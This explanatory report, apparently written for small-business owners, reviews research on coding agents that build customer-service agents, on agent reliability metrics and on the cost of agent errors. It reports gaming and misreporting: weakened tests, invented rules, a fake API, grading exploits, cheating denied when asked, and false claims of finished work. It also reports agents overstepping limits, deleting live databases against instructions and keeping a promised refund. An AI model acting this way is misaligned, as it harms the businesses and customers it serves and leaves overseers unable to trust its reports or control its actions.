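Shi and colleagues tested six pairings of a model with a coding agent. Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, scored highest, at 23.9%. GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex came next with 22.0%, and the other four scored between 14.9% and 18.0%. An expert working with a model built reference agents that scored 82.2%.

| Business | Facts in its policy | Tasks | Claude Opus 5 | Expert reference |
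|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 85 | 6 | 55.9% | 82.3% |
| Retail | 119 | 6 | 72.8% | 84.0% |
| Telecom | 155 | 6 | 48.2% | 93.8% |
| Banking | 2,969 | 35 | 5.9% | 79.8% |

Banking supplies two-thirds of the tasks and lowers the average. If each business counted equally, Opus 5 would score about 46% and the expert about 85%. The bank is also a poor model for a small firm, since a single banking task can involve up to 580 facts. The plumbing company might have several dozen rules, which is closer to the airline's number.

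For a small firm, then, the results for the airline, the retailer and the telecom company are a better guide than the headline figure, but they are still poor. Even on retail, where Opus 5 did best, the agents it built scored less than three-quarters of the maximum. The expert's agents also failed fairly often, so a good specification is not enough to make an agent dependable.

On average, these builds cost $42 and took 3.6 hours with Opus 5, and cost $18 and took 48 minutes with GPT-5.6 Sol. At those prices, an owner would have good reason to try a coding agent before paying a consultant for even a day. But the agent it built would run, which would make it harder for her to notice that a large share of its answers may be wrong.

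### Why the agents fell short

The largest losses came from rules that the developer agents never read. In the tasks that covered the whole bank, each developer agent opened fewer than 80 of about 1,700 files, ran between 22 and 53 keyword searches, and built its agent from the results. The score on these tasks was 1.1%. When a customer asked which credit card to get, one finished agent replied that it had no verified list of the bank's cards.

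Keyword search works well in program code, where a function has one name and one definition, but badly in office records. In one of the bank's chat threads, employees discuss why a refund tool keeps rejecting a second credit. One blames a software update, and another is sure the tool resets overnight. The correct explanation comes in the last of 40 replies: the bank allows one credit per conversation and then none for 14 days. A search for the tool's name can turn up the wrong guesses as easily as the answer.

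Developer agents can read code thoroughly. When a task included an existing agent, the developer agent read all of that agent's code within the first twenty steps in every build that Shi and colleagues examined. However, the same developer agents opened under 5% of the business's records.

They also rarely messaged the client. When 20 to 25 requirements were known only to the client, they asked at most four questions, and messages to the client made up 0.3% of their actions. One searched three times for a memo mentioned in the records, called the gap "inherent to the task" and submitted its agent. The client would have supplied the missing figure, $2,500, if asked. Another wrote a list of open questions in a planning file and never sent them.

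Builds in which the developer agent asked no questions scored 0.16 on average, and those with four or more questions scored 0.50. Easier tasks or better developer agents may explain some of that gap. Sierra's *Hyper-𝜏-bench*, the company's own account of the benchmark, gives a fairer comparison by including only tasks on which the expert's agents scored 95% to 100%. On those tasks, builds with no questions scored 5%, those with one question 15% and those with two questions 25%. Only four or five tasks in the paper's list qualify, so the figures are uncertain, but it makes sense that a developer agent that asks for a missing rule is more likely to follow it.

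Shi and colleagues report that every question they saw came from a visible problem, such as two records that disagreed or a reference to a missing document. Suppose the plumbing company's owner gives a coding agent her price list and last year's emails and asks for an agent that answers enquiries. Nothing in these files contradicts the listed prices or indicates that the landlord gets a discount or that the company doesn't quote for gas work unseen, so the coding agent has no reason to suspect either rule. It will probably build an agent that overcharges the landlord and quotes for a gas boiler based on a stranger's two-sentence enquiry.

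The developer agents also did little design work. In 92% of builds, the finished agent was a single model in a loop with tools, like the plumbing firm's agent. This can be a good choice, as simple loops also did best on the practical tasks in the Meta-Agent Challenge. But in a separate trial on the telecom business, the score rose from 31% to 67% after Shi and colleagues added one line of advice: sort customers' requests by purpose, and review each action before carrying it out. In another build, the existing agent already sorted requests this way, but the developer agent treated the sorting as a fault and removed it.

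In every build that started from an existing agent, the language model rewrote the agent without running it first, and so had no way to tell which parts worked.

The developer agents missed faults in the API that produced no visible error. None noticed that some search results continued on a second page, even though a marker for the next page appeared in one of their own test transcripts. They all noticed when a booking request timed out. Those that reported the timeout to the client learned how to check whether the booking had gone through, and the agents they built recovered such bookings. Others guessed whether it had, and one finished agent told a customer that "the booking did not go through" when it had.

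The same fault could easily affect the plumbing firm's calendar. Suppose the firm has 45 visits on Thursday and the calendar's API returns 25 at a time, earliest first. An agent that reads only the first page sees a full morning and an empty afternoon. It offers a customer three o'clock, when every plumber is already booked. The coding agent might have tested the booking agent with ten invented bookings, which fit on one page, and found no problem. The owner would learn of the fault when two customers expected the same plumber.

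Quiet faults are also common in the software that agents are built on. *Where Agent Frameworks Fall Short* (Zhu, Mu and colleagues, 2026) classified 5,669 bug reports about five popular frameworks, the ready-made code that many people use to build scaffolds. In 76% of the reports, the main symptom was that the software did the wrong thing rather than, for example, crashing. People can report only the faults they notice, so the reports probably undercount quiet faults.

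Twenty-one builds went over budget, and in ten of them the penalty wiped out a positive score. One developer agent submitted an agent that had passed 49% of its trials at three times the budget, even though the test tool printed the cost after every trial run. More often, the developer agents left money unused. The finished agents of the main configurations spent about half to three-quarters of their budget on average, compared with 96% for the expert's agents. The developer agents could have spent the rest on a better model or longer instructions.

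The coding agents seemed to choose models more out of habit than from testing. Of the agents that Codex built, 96% ran on a model from OpenAI, which makes Codex. Of those that Claude Code built, 53% ran on a model from Anthropic, which makes Claude Code. An owner who uses an AI company's coding agent may therefore end up also paying that company for the finished agent's model, without anyone having compared the alternatives.

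Twelve builds also finished with at least half of their eight hours unused. In one, the model stopped 6.6 hours early without having asked the client about 19 requirements.

### Tests that hide faults

Shi and colleagues describe in detail one build in which a careful developer agent still went wrong. GPT-5.6 Sol was building an agent for the retailer. It read the handbook and several case files, then asked the client to confirm the exact wording for transferring a customer to a person and how long a refund takes. It wrote the agent and invented some customers to test it on.

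In the first trial, the agent could not cancel an order because the API's manual listed a field as "status" but the API returned "orderStatus". The developer agent found and fixed the mismatch, then tested refunds, returns and attempts to see someone else's account. After 18 minutes, all ten of its tests had passed, the cost was below the budget, and it submitted the agent.

The agent scored 59.7% in the final tests, compared with 85.8% for the expert's agent. About two-fifths of the customers had problems that fell under rules the developer agent's ten tests never covered. Those tests found a real fault in the code, but they couldn't reveal rules the developer agent hadn't learned, because it wrote them itself. Test customers that the owner describes from memory would have less of this weakness.

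Other builds were less careful. When an agent failed a test, the developer agent often changed the test to fit the wrong behaviour. In six runs, all with the coding agent Kimi Code, it weakened the failing tests. Another developer agent could not find a presentation cited in the records, so it made up the missing rule, wrote a test for it and adjusted the agent until the test passed. One had trouble with bookings through the real API, so it wrote an imitation API on which the bookings worked, tested the agent against that, and submitted it without fixing the original problem.

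In each of these cases, a business owner who asked for evidence would see a list of passed tests. In some runs of both τ^τ-bench and the Meta-Agent Challenge, developer agents also tried to game the official grading but gained nothing by it.

### Results when the requirements are in writing

*AgentSWE* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, October 2026) tested whether a written specification is enough for a developer agent to build a good agent. The developer agents received a document that set out the goal, tools and limits of the agent they had to build, along with two example cases to practise on. *AgentSWE* then tested the finished agent on six hidden cases, which covered parts of the document that the examples left out.

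The benchmark has ten tasks of this sort, ten that add features to an existing agent, and five that try to raise an agent's score on some measure. The best developer agents averaged 19.1 out of 100 for new agents and 31.6 for added features. On the five score-raising tasks, no developer agent closed on average more than 5% of the gap to a perfect score, and only 13 of 25 attempts improved the agent.

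New agents that scored at least 90 on the practice cases averaged 9.9 on the hidden ones. The developer agents had built something that fitted two examples but neglected requirements in the document. Some of the code looked complete but did nothing when it ran. Both the developer agents and the agents they built sometimes reported finishing work when their own records showed otherwise. Wang and colleagues tried giving the developer agents more examples, a fixed design, more time and an instruction to test their work, but although the scores changed, they stayed low.

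A demonstration is therefore weak evidence for an owner. If she describes two typical enquiries and the agent handles both, she still knows little about how it will handle a different kind. Writing out her rules would help, but the coding agent might still skip any that her examples do not test.

For a plumbing company, the gap between practice and hidden cases is more informative than the 19.1 figure. The tasks included proving theorems and translating scientific documents, which are very different from quoting for a tap repair. The points also measure partial credit rather than the share of customers an agent would serve correctly. GPT-5.6 Sol drafted the task materials, competed as a developer agent and graded the new agents, although the researchers checked its drafts.

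### How far the results apply

The 82.2% reference score in τ^τ-bench comes from an expert who was one of the benchmark's authors and worked from the full set of facts that the developer agents had to discover. It shows that the tasks are largely solvable within their budgets. Sierra's account describes the expert as "an engineer with deep context", which could suggest that an ordinary engineer would do as well. The score is not an estimate of what a consultant would achieve, because a consultant would start without those facts. Nobody has measured how often human builders ask the right questions on these tasks.

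The paper comes from Sierra and Princeton University. Sierra sells customer-service agents and helps large companies launch them, so it benefits if businesses conclude that coding agents can't do this work alone. Its annual revenue has passed $400 million, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Sierra raises $1.75B at a $30B valuation for AI customer service agents*. But Sierra has published the benchmark's code, so others can check the results, and Wang and colleagues, who work at Chinese research institutions, reached a similar conclusion with different tasks.

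Each configuration built each agent only once. The Meta-Agent Challenge shows how much results can vary between attempts, so the result for any single task is weak evidence. The average over 53 tasks is more reliable, but the difference between 23.9% and 22.0% is too small to show that Claude Opus 5 is the better builder.

The simulated businesses are tidier than real ones because every fact is in a file or in the client's memory, and the client always knows which version is current. The plumbing firm's owner may never have decided what happens when a customer cancels an hour before a visit, and two of her staff may follow different rules without knowing it. The benchmark also stops when the developer agent submits its work, so it does not measure what happens when prices or software change. Ge and colleagues found the same gap across research on building agents. Testing receives more attention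 than any other stage, but most of the evidence comes from controlled trials and little from agents in long-term use.

In other respects the benchmark is harder than real life. Its client never volunteers information, whereas an owner who wants a working agent would probably mention the gas rule if she thought of it. She could also watch the agent handle a few enquiries and point out its mistakes. The benchmark tests coding agents working almost alone, and its results may not apply to plain-language builders such as Zapier's, where the owner writes much of the specification herself.

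Newer models may do better. In the Meta-Agent Challenge, moving from Claude Opus 4.6 to 4.7 raised the average score for software repair from 44.3% to 60.9%, and for command-line jobs from 26.2% to 39.3%. AI companies have released stronger models since Shi and colleagues ran their tests, so 23.9% is probably an underestimate of what a developer agent could score at the end of 2026. It is less clear that stronger models will ask more questions, because GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 were already able to ask the client about a missing rule and mostly did not.

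## How reliable finished agents are at business work

Even a well-built agent can answer the same enquiry correctly on Monday and wrongly on Tuesday, because a language model's output varies between runs and a small difference early in a task can change how it ends. Most test results give only average success, the share of attempts that end well. They leave out reliability, which is how consistently an agent succeeds at a given kind of task. The owner of a small firm needs to know both, because average success determines how many customers get a wrong answer, and reliability affects whether she can tell in advance which ones.

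### Average success and pass^k

Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) proposed a measure of reliability in *τ-bench*, an earlier customer-service benchmark from Sierra. The measure, pass^k, is the probability that an agent succeeds on all of k independent attempts at the same task, averaged over tasks. If there are T tasks and the agent solves task t with probability p_t, then:

pass^k = (p₁^k + p₂^k + … + p_T^k) / T

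When k = 1, this is the average success rate. Researchers can't observe the probabilities directly, so they run each task several times and calculate the share of possible groups of k runs that contain only successes. If an agent solves a task in four of five runs, six of the ten possible pairs contain two successes, so the estimate for k = 2 is 0.6.

Suppose the twelve-person plumbing company tries two agents on ten equally common kinds of request. Both get 90% right on average.

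| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of success | 90% on every kind | 100% on nine kinds, 0% on the tenth |
| Average success | 90% | 90% |
| pass^8 | 0.43 | 0.90 |
| Chance of passing one trial of each kind | 35% | 0% |

Each agent would get about 100 of the firm's 1,000 monthly requests wrong. But agent B makes all its mistakes on one kind of request, perhaps jobs where the landlord pays and the tenant lets the plumber in. The owner would find the problem the first time she tried such a request, and could send all requests of that kind to a member of staff. Agent A could make a mistake on any kind of request. It has about a one-in-three chance of passing all ten of her trials, and if it did, she would have no reason to expect 100 mistakes a month.

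Pass@k, a similar-looking measure, is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. Agent A's pass@8 is almost exactly 100%. That figure is useful when someone can check eight drafts and keep a good one, but not when a customer gets only one reply.

### Errors over many steps

To book a visit, an agent might have to find the customer's record, look up the price, check the calendar, save the booking and confirm it. If a task needs all n of its steps, and each step succeeds independently with probability p, the agent completes the task with probability p^n. At 99% per step, it completes a 20-step task 82% of the time. At 95% per step, it completes the same task only 36% of the time.

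This formula can be too pessimistic because agents can notice and repair their mistakes. If an agent gets 5% of steps wrong but corrects four out of five of those errors, only 1% of steps stay wrong, and it completes 82% of its tasks rather than 36%. But an agent can only repair mistakes it can detect. It will probably try again if the calendar returns an error message, but an outdated price looks the same as a current one. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) points out that agents work well in software engineering because programs can check the output and errors surface quickly. Agents struggle most where nobody can check a result immediately.

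Errors also tend to cluster. Suppose 5% of the plumbing firm's customer records are so muddled that every step goes wrong, and the agent handles the rest perfectly. The agent still averages 95% success per step, but it completes 95% of its tasks. But one mistake can also cause others. Reid and colleagues note that early errors in long plans compound over every later step. The formula is therefore useful as a warning about long tasks, but it predicts an agent's results poorly. An owner learns more by counting how many tasks the agent completed correctly from start to finish.

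### Customer service and sales tests

τ-bench, like τ^τ-bench, uses a language model to play the customers, here those of an airline and an online shop. In 2024 GPT-4o, then a leading model, completed about 61% of the retail tasks on a single attempt, but its pass^8 was under 25%. If it had a 61% chance of solving every task, its pass^8 would have been only 2%. It was therefore somewhere between agents A and B, because it nearly always solved some tasks and solved others only sometimes.

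Average scores have risen a lot since then. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) added a telecom company whose customers must do some things themselves, such as changing a setting on their phone. GPT-4.1 completed 34% of these tasks in mid-2025, and that December OpenAI reported 98.7% for GPT-5.2. Errors in the benchmark also caused some of the early failures. A later review found errors in 24 of the 50 original airline tasks.

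A small firm's own agent is unlikely to reach 98.7%, because these tests give the agent a complete policy. In τ^τ-bench, AI systems had to find the rules before building their agents, and those agents did much worse as a result.

*CRMArena-Pro* (Huang, Prabhakar and colleagues, 2025), from the software company Salesforce, tested agents on sales and service work in a simulated customer database. The best agents completed about 58% of tasks when the request contained everything they needed, but about 35% when they had to get details from the user over several messages. They did best on set workflows, completing over 83% of those tasks. The agents almost never recognised on their own that a request was for confidential information. Newer models would probably score higher, but a plumbing firm can still expect fewer errors from an agent that sorts messages by fixed rules than from one that has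 to find out what a customer wants.

Agents score lower on tests of longer and less tidy work. OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra is suited to updating customer records and organising a calendar. It scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, compared with 65.7% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. EconoTimes' *ORGWorld Benchmark Finds AI Agents Struggle in Simulated Workdays* (2026) reports a test of 18 models in simulated nine-hour workdays, where duties changed and the agent had to follow the organisation's rules without constant direction. Claude Fable 5.2 completed 69.6% of the days and Gemini 4 Carbon 55.4%, while 13 models completed fewer than 20%.

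A failed day may contain only one or two mistakes. The plumbing firm's agent handles nearly fifty requests a day. If it got 99.3% of them right, with errors falling at random, it would finish only about 70% of days without a mistake. The same agent can therefore score much lower on whole days than on single requests.

Zapier's *AutomationBench AI benchmark leaderboard* covers software closer to what small firms use, with tasks involving 47 business tools in areas such as sales, support and finance. The scoring compares the final state of the records with fixed criteria, so it doesn't rely on another model to judge the work. But checking only the records can miss errors in what an agent tells customers, such as saying a booking is at eleven o'clock when the calendar has it at ten.

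### Consistency, robustness and predictability

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measured reliability in more detail. They took their approach from fields such as aviation and nuclear power, where engineers ask how a system fails as well as how often. They measured three properties on a scale from 0 to 1 and averaged them into an overall score:

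- **Consistency** is whether repeated runs of a task give the same result, follow a similar path and cost a similar amount. For results, the score on each task is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. An agent that approves a valid refund in three runs out of five scores 0.04. One that approves it every time scores 1, but so does one that refuses it every time, so the score is useful only alongside average success.
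- **Robustness** is how much success the agent keeps when conditions change. If it completes 80% of tasks normally and 72% when customers phrase their requests differently, its robustness to wording is 0.72/0.80 = 0.9.
- **Predictability** is whether the agent's confidence matches its results. After each task the agent rates its confidence, c, from 0 to 1. The score is 1 minus the average of (c − y)², where y is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. A wrong answer given with 90% confidence costs 0.81 on that task, and a right one costs only 0.01.

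The researchers tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. For customer service they used the 26 airline tasks from τ-bench that remained after the review, and for general office assistance they used GAIA, a set of 165 tasks that involve browsing the web and handling files. Each model attempted every task five times. The researchers also reworded the instructions in five ways, made tools fail with a probability of 20%, and changed details such as date formats and the names of data fields.

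Over 24 months of model releases, overall reliability improved only slightly. It rose moderately in customer service and hardly at all on the GAIA benchmark, even though average success rose substantially on both. Models that could solve a task often did not solve it on every run. They tended to choose similar actions each time but in a different order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because a larger model has more ways to approach a task.

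Most models handled failing tools and changed data formats well, but some did noticeably worse when the same instruction was reworded. That matters to the plumbing firm because a customer who writes "my tap's dripping" should get the same price as one who writes "water coming from kitchen faucet".

Recent models' confidence matched their average success fairly well, so a model that reports 80% confidence is now closer to being right 80% of the time. But on GAIA, models had not become much better at reporting lower confidence on the tasks they failed. An agent that reports 90% confidence on every request can be right 90% of the time, but its confidence scores won't help its owner find the mistakes.

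Rabanser and colleagues kept safety out of the overall score because an average can hide a rare disaster. In the customer-service tasks, they counted unauthorised changes, wrong amounts, skipped identity checks and cases where a customer persuaded the agent to break policy. The newest models committed these violations much less often than older ones. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation for all models. Serious violations were rare. This fits the pattern described in the survey *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026), in which most agent failures do little harm and a few are catastrophic.

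The study has clear limits. Twenty-six airline tasks are a small sample of business work, the researchers used one scaffold for each benchmark, and a language model judged the safety violations. The newest models tested included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and companies have released much stronger ones since.

### Whether the work is good enough to use

The research group Epoch AI tried to have AI do some of the group's work, including data analysis, graphic design and research planning. In October 2026, it gave six models 11 realistic tasks, and staff graded the results against the standard they expect of an employee (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could safely hand the task over to the model.

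Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with an average of 65%. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) call this "still a failed task", because Epoch would have rejected or revised all of this work if a person had submitted it. The missing 35% may also be the hardest part, since the models did better on clearly defined work than on tasks that needed judgment.

GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other models but set their text limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported the missing answers as an important finding about the models, an error that would have been easy to miss. An agent at the plumbing company could similarly give the owner a confident, well-written summary saying that interest in boiler servicing had fallen, when the agent had failed to read half the enquiries.

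In November, Epoch tested six newer models. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 about 82%, although the two are roughly level on Epoch's index of standard benchmarks. An owner therefore can't rely on a benchmark ranking to choose the better model for her work.

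Freelance projects are harder still. HCAMag's *Your AI agent isn’t as capable as you think, research finds* describes the Remote Labor Index, which tests agents on real projects from freelance platforms. The best agent completed 2.5% of them to a professional standard in late 2025, and by mid-2026 the figure was still under 5%. Most of a plumbing firm's requests are much smaller than a freelance project, so these results are a better guide to how agents handle a whole job than to how they quote for a tap.

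Even the work benchmarks don't test whether an agent can notice that a task needs doing, which somebody in a small firm has to do first. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) reviewed the Remote Labor Index and two similar tests and found that their tasks were well defined and fairly self-contained.

### Agents that cheat

An agent can also appear to succeed without doing the job, by finding a shortcut that satisfies the measure of success but defeats its purpose. Researchers call this reward hacking. For example, an agent told to reduce the number of open complaints might close them without answering them.

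In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which includes a test of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. For each of 20 models, it gives the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that the scenarios cover 11 environments and that Gray Swan ran each variant five times.

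| Model | Runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion. The space was free, so a simple check would have passed.

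The exact rates are uncertain: for Claude Opus 5.5, which also scored 4.1%, plausible values range from 1.2% to 7.8%. Gray Swan funds its public tests itself but sells private ones to AI developers. A test of cheating also probably gives agents more chances to cheat than a plumbing firm's inbox would, so 62.8% is not a forecast for a small firm. But the gap between the best and worst models is far larger than the uncertainty, and it matters for an owner who picked a model by price or whose agent-building tool chose one for her.

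She can't settle the matter by asking the agent. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks. All five cheated, and most would not admit it when asked, according to *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026). AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports cheating in all of the institute's tests of what models can do.

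Cheating is also a reason to be careful with the other scores in this field, since a high score could partly reflect weaknesses in the test. NIST, the US standards agency, warns that cheating is already a problem for people who run agent benchmarks and may grow as models get better at finding new ways to cheat.

### Agents in charge of a shop

Benchmarks usually end after one task. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a longer test, in which an agent managed a shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month that year. Anthropic ran the test with Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents by giving them businesses to run. The shop was a small refrigerator with some baskets and a tablet for payment. The agent, which ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7, chose the stock, set prices, ordered goods and answered customers over Slack, a workplace chat program. People from Andon Labs did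 the physical work.

The business started with about $1,000 and ended with under $800. The agent was good at finding suppliers for unusual products, but it passed up an offer of $100 for a six-pack of soft drinks that cost $15 online. For a while it told customers to send money to a payment account that didn't exist. It also sold metal cubes, which had become an office joke, at a loss.

Customers often talked the agent into discounts. One employee pointed out that a staff discount made little sense when nearly all the customers were Anthropic staff. The agent announced that it would end discounts but was offering them again within days. It had produced the right policy but didn't stick to it.

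In the second phase, which Anthropic reported in December 2025, the shop moved to Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5, and expanded to New York and London. Anthropic gave the agent a customer database, stock records with the cost of each item, and better product research tools. It also added a second agent as chief executive to keep the first one focused on profit.

Weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared. The chief executive agent cut discounts by about 80%, but it approved requests to be lenient with customers about eight times as often as it refused them. Anthropic gave more credit to procedures. The shop agent, which had tended to promise too much, now had to check an item's cost and delivery time before quoting a price. The model and the scaffold both changed, so the results do not show how much each contributed.

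The shop also remained easy to manipulate. In late 2025 *The Wall Street Journal* let a version of it run a vending machine in its newsroom. Stern (2025) reports in *We Let AI Run Our Office Vending Machine* that journalists persuaded the agent to give away nearly all its stock, and that it bought a PlayStation and a live fish. It ended more than $1,000 in the red. An agent acting as chief executive helped for a time, until a journalist presented forged documents from a board meeting. Many of a plumbing firm's customers would ask for a discount, though few would go to that much trouble to get one.

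Andon Labs also runs Vending-Bench 2, a simulation in which an agent starts with $500 and operates a vending machine for a year. In February 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 finished with about $8,000 on average, compared with about $5,500 for the previous leader, Gemini 3 Pro. Its instructions were to do whatever it took to maximise its balance. In one run it promised a customer a $3.50 refund for an expired snack, then kept the money. An owner who looked only at the bank balance would have seen a better result and missed the unpaid refund.

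### Decay after launch

An agent that is correct when a company deploys it can be wrong six months later, because its behaviour is fixed while the business goes on changing. Omran, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) call this the "static agent dilemma" in *AGENT GYM*. They work at Google Cloud and propose software to correct agents after launch, so they have a stake in the problem, but the mechanism is simple.

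Suppose the plumbing company raises the price of a tap repair from $140 to $155. If the agent looks up the price list for every quote, its next quote will be right as long as someone has updated the list. But if the prices were copied into the agent's instructions when it was built, it will keep quoting $140. The same applies when the company stops serving a suburb, changes its cancellation fee or loses its only plumber with a gas licence.

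These small changes add up. Suppose an agent handles 95% of requests correctly at launch, and each month a new change affects another 1% of requests. If nobody updates the agent, it will get about 84% right after a year. These figures are illustrative because *AGENT GYM* describes the mechanism but doesn't measure the rate of decay. Accuracy would fall faster at a firm whose prices change weekly.

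Pass^k on the original tests would not reveal any of this, because the agent quotes the old price every time and the test still expects it. The software around the agent can change as well. The models that Rabanser and colleagues tested mostly coped with reordered data and new date formats, which suggests they could probably handle minor updates to a calendar or payment system. But no model can work out from an unchanged price list that the owner wants to charge more. Rabanser and colleagues recommend rerunning tests at regular intervals, which helps only if someone also updates the expected answers.

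Fixing a wrong rule can be slow even after someone notices it. Omran and colleagues write that in a company, an expert usually explains the problem, an engineer interprets the explanation and changes the agent, and the expert checks the result. In a small firm the owner is the expert, and there may be no engineer to make the change.

### Whether newer models remove the problem

There is a good case that newer models remove much of the unreliability of earlier agents. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, writes that the remaining weaknesses of the best models are no longer simple errors or made-up facts. The newest models in the Rabanser study broke fewer rules than older ones. Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1% of Gray Swan's runs, and Opus 5.5 in 4.1%. Epoch removed a basic charting task from its test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch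 now partly automates charting in its own work.

Higher average success also improves reliability directly. Rabanser and colleagues accept that an agent that always succeeds is perfectly consistent, but they argue that current agents are far from 100% on realistic work and that two agents with the same average can differ a lot in how they fail. They also expect the gap to last because people keep moving on to harder tasks. Small firms may well do the same, since an owner whose agent handles quotes reliably has a reason to let it issue refunds.

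The finding that capability has risen faster than consistency is best supported for models released up to mid-2026. It may not hold equally for Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra, which that study did not include. The later evidence is mixed. Fable 5.2 does much better than earlier models on Epoch's tasks, but it still fell short of the employee standard on all of them and failed about three in ten simulated workdays. Many small firms will also run their agents on cheaper models.

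For short requests with written rules, a leading model probably makes few enough mistakes to be useful, especially if a person reads its drafts. Letting it act alone requires much higher reliability. If agent A's errors remained evenly spread, it would have to succeed on 98.7% of attempts, up from 90%, for its pass^8 to match agent B's 0.90. It would still make 13 mistakes a month at the plumbing company, and a new model would not correct a price that the owner forgot to update.

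## What an agent's errors cost a small firm

Thirteen mistakes a month could cost the plumbing company almost nothing or put it out of business. A customer who gets the wrong arrival time may only phone to complain, while losing every customer record could stop work for days. The owner can therefore learn little about her potential losses from the error rate alone.

### What makes an error expensive

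The cost of an error depends mainly on whether anyone can undo it, how long it goes unnoticed, how often it repeats in that time, and who it hurts.

| Error at the plumbing company | Can the firm undo it? | When would someone notice? | Does it repeat? | Who loses? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Books a visit when every plumber is busy | Yes, with an apology and a new time | The same day | Sometimes | The customer, a little |
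| Quotes an old price that is $15 too low | Rarely, since customers have already paid | Perhaps after months | On every tap repair | The firm |
| Deletes the customer records | Only from a backup | Within hours | No | The firm and everyone with a booking |
| Files a report of a gas smell as a routine enquiry | No | Perhaps only after an accident | Whenever a customer words it the same way | The customer, possibly fatally |

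How soon the owner notices an error matters most when the error repeats. If the firm does 40 tap repairs a month, the old price costs it $600 a month. An owner who notices after a week has lost about $150, and one who notices after six months has lost $3,600.

Quoting an old price is a silent error, a wrong result that looks normal and raises no alarm. The customer pays the quoted price and leaves satisfied. A deleted database is easier to notice because everything that depends on it stops working.

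Large companies also miss silent errors. Gaetano (2026), in *84% of execs trust AI is accurate*, reports that 26% of executives said internal audits had found AI errors that had already reached the board or people outside the company. At a plumbing firm without internal auditors, the same errors would probably go unnoticed for longer.

### Two deleted databases

PocketOS makes software for car-rental businesses. On April 24, 2026, it lost its live database to Cursor, a coding agent, which was running on Claude Opus 4.6. Mallett (2026), in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database — Then Apologized*, gives no headcount, but the founder, Jer Crane, dealt with the emergency himself, which suggests a small company. The loss happened as follows:

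1. The agent was working in a staging environment, a copy of the system for testing, when it ran into a login credential that did not match.
2. It had access to a token, a kind of password for programs, from Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. The AI Incident Database's *Railway API* entry describes the token as broadly scoped, which means that it allowed far more than the task required.
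3. The agent tried to fix the mismatch by telling Railway to delete a volume, the virtual disk that held the live database. Railway's API obeyed at once and asked for no confirmation.
4. Railway kept the volume's backups on the same volume, so they disappeared too. The newest backup Crane could restore was three months old.

The deletion took nine seconds. The agent's instructions prohibited destructive or irreversible actions without permission, but nothing enforced them. When Crane asked why it had done this, the agent wrote that it had "decided to do it on my own". A model's account of its own reasons is weak evidence of what caused its behaviour, but the incident shows that a written rule can fail to prevent a destructive action.

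PocketOS was down for about 30 hours over a weekend, and its car-rental customers lost access to their records and bookings. Railway recovered the data two days after the deletion, so the lasting harm was the outage, the lost staff time and any loss of customers' trust.

Abdelwahab, writing for Railway, explains that when a person deletes a volume from the company's dashboard, Railway waits 48 hours before erasing it, which gives the person time to undo a mistake. Until that week, deletions through the API had no such delay, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database*, so an agent's command could not be undone. Railway has since applied the delay to API deletions too. A token with fewer permissions would also have prevented the loss, and a backup stored elsewhere would have limited it.

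PocketOS was fortunate to get its data back. In *Postgress volume lost*, a thread on Railway's support forum, another customer asked for help with a volume deleted 11 days before PocketOS's, and a Railway employee replied that API deletions were immediate and permanent. In *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, a children's science education business in Canada asked for the kind of recovery PocketOS had received. It was told that its case was very different because its command had erased data inside the database and left the volume in place; Railway's safeguard covered deleted volumes. Neither customer blamed an agent, but an agent with the same access could send either command.

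A similar loss in July 2025 involved Replit, a service that builds and runs applications from plain-language instructions. Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, which runs events and a community for software companies, was building an application on his own and described the experience on X. He had told Replit's agent to make no more changes, but it deleted the live database, which held records on about 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies.

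The agent told Lemkin that he could not restore the data. He tried anyway, and Replit's rollback feature worked. If he had believed the agent, the loss would have been permanent. He also reported that the agent had earlier hidden faults in the application by inventing data, an error that a non-specialist would struggle to spot.

The agent could delete the records because it worked on the live application's database during development. Replit's chief executive apologised and announced that the company would automatically separate development and live databases. As at PocketOS, the user had given a clear instruction, but the software did not enforce it.

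### Calls that counted as answered

An agent can do serious harm with much less access. Some British GP surgeries (family doctors' practices) use an AI receptionist called Emma to answer the phone. It asks callers what they need and sends their answers to staff as a written request. It doesn't diagnose anyone, and a person decides what happens next.

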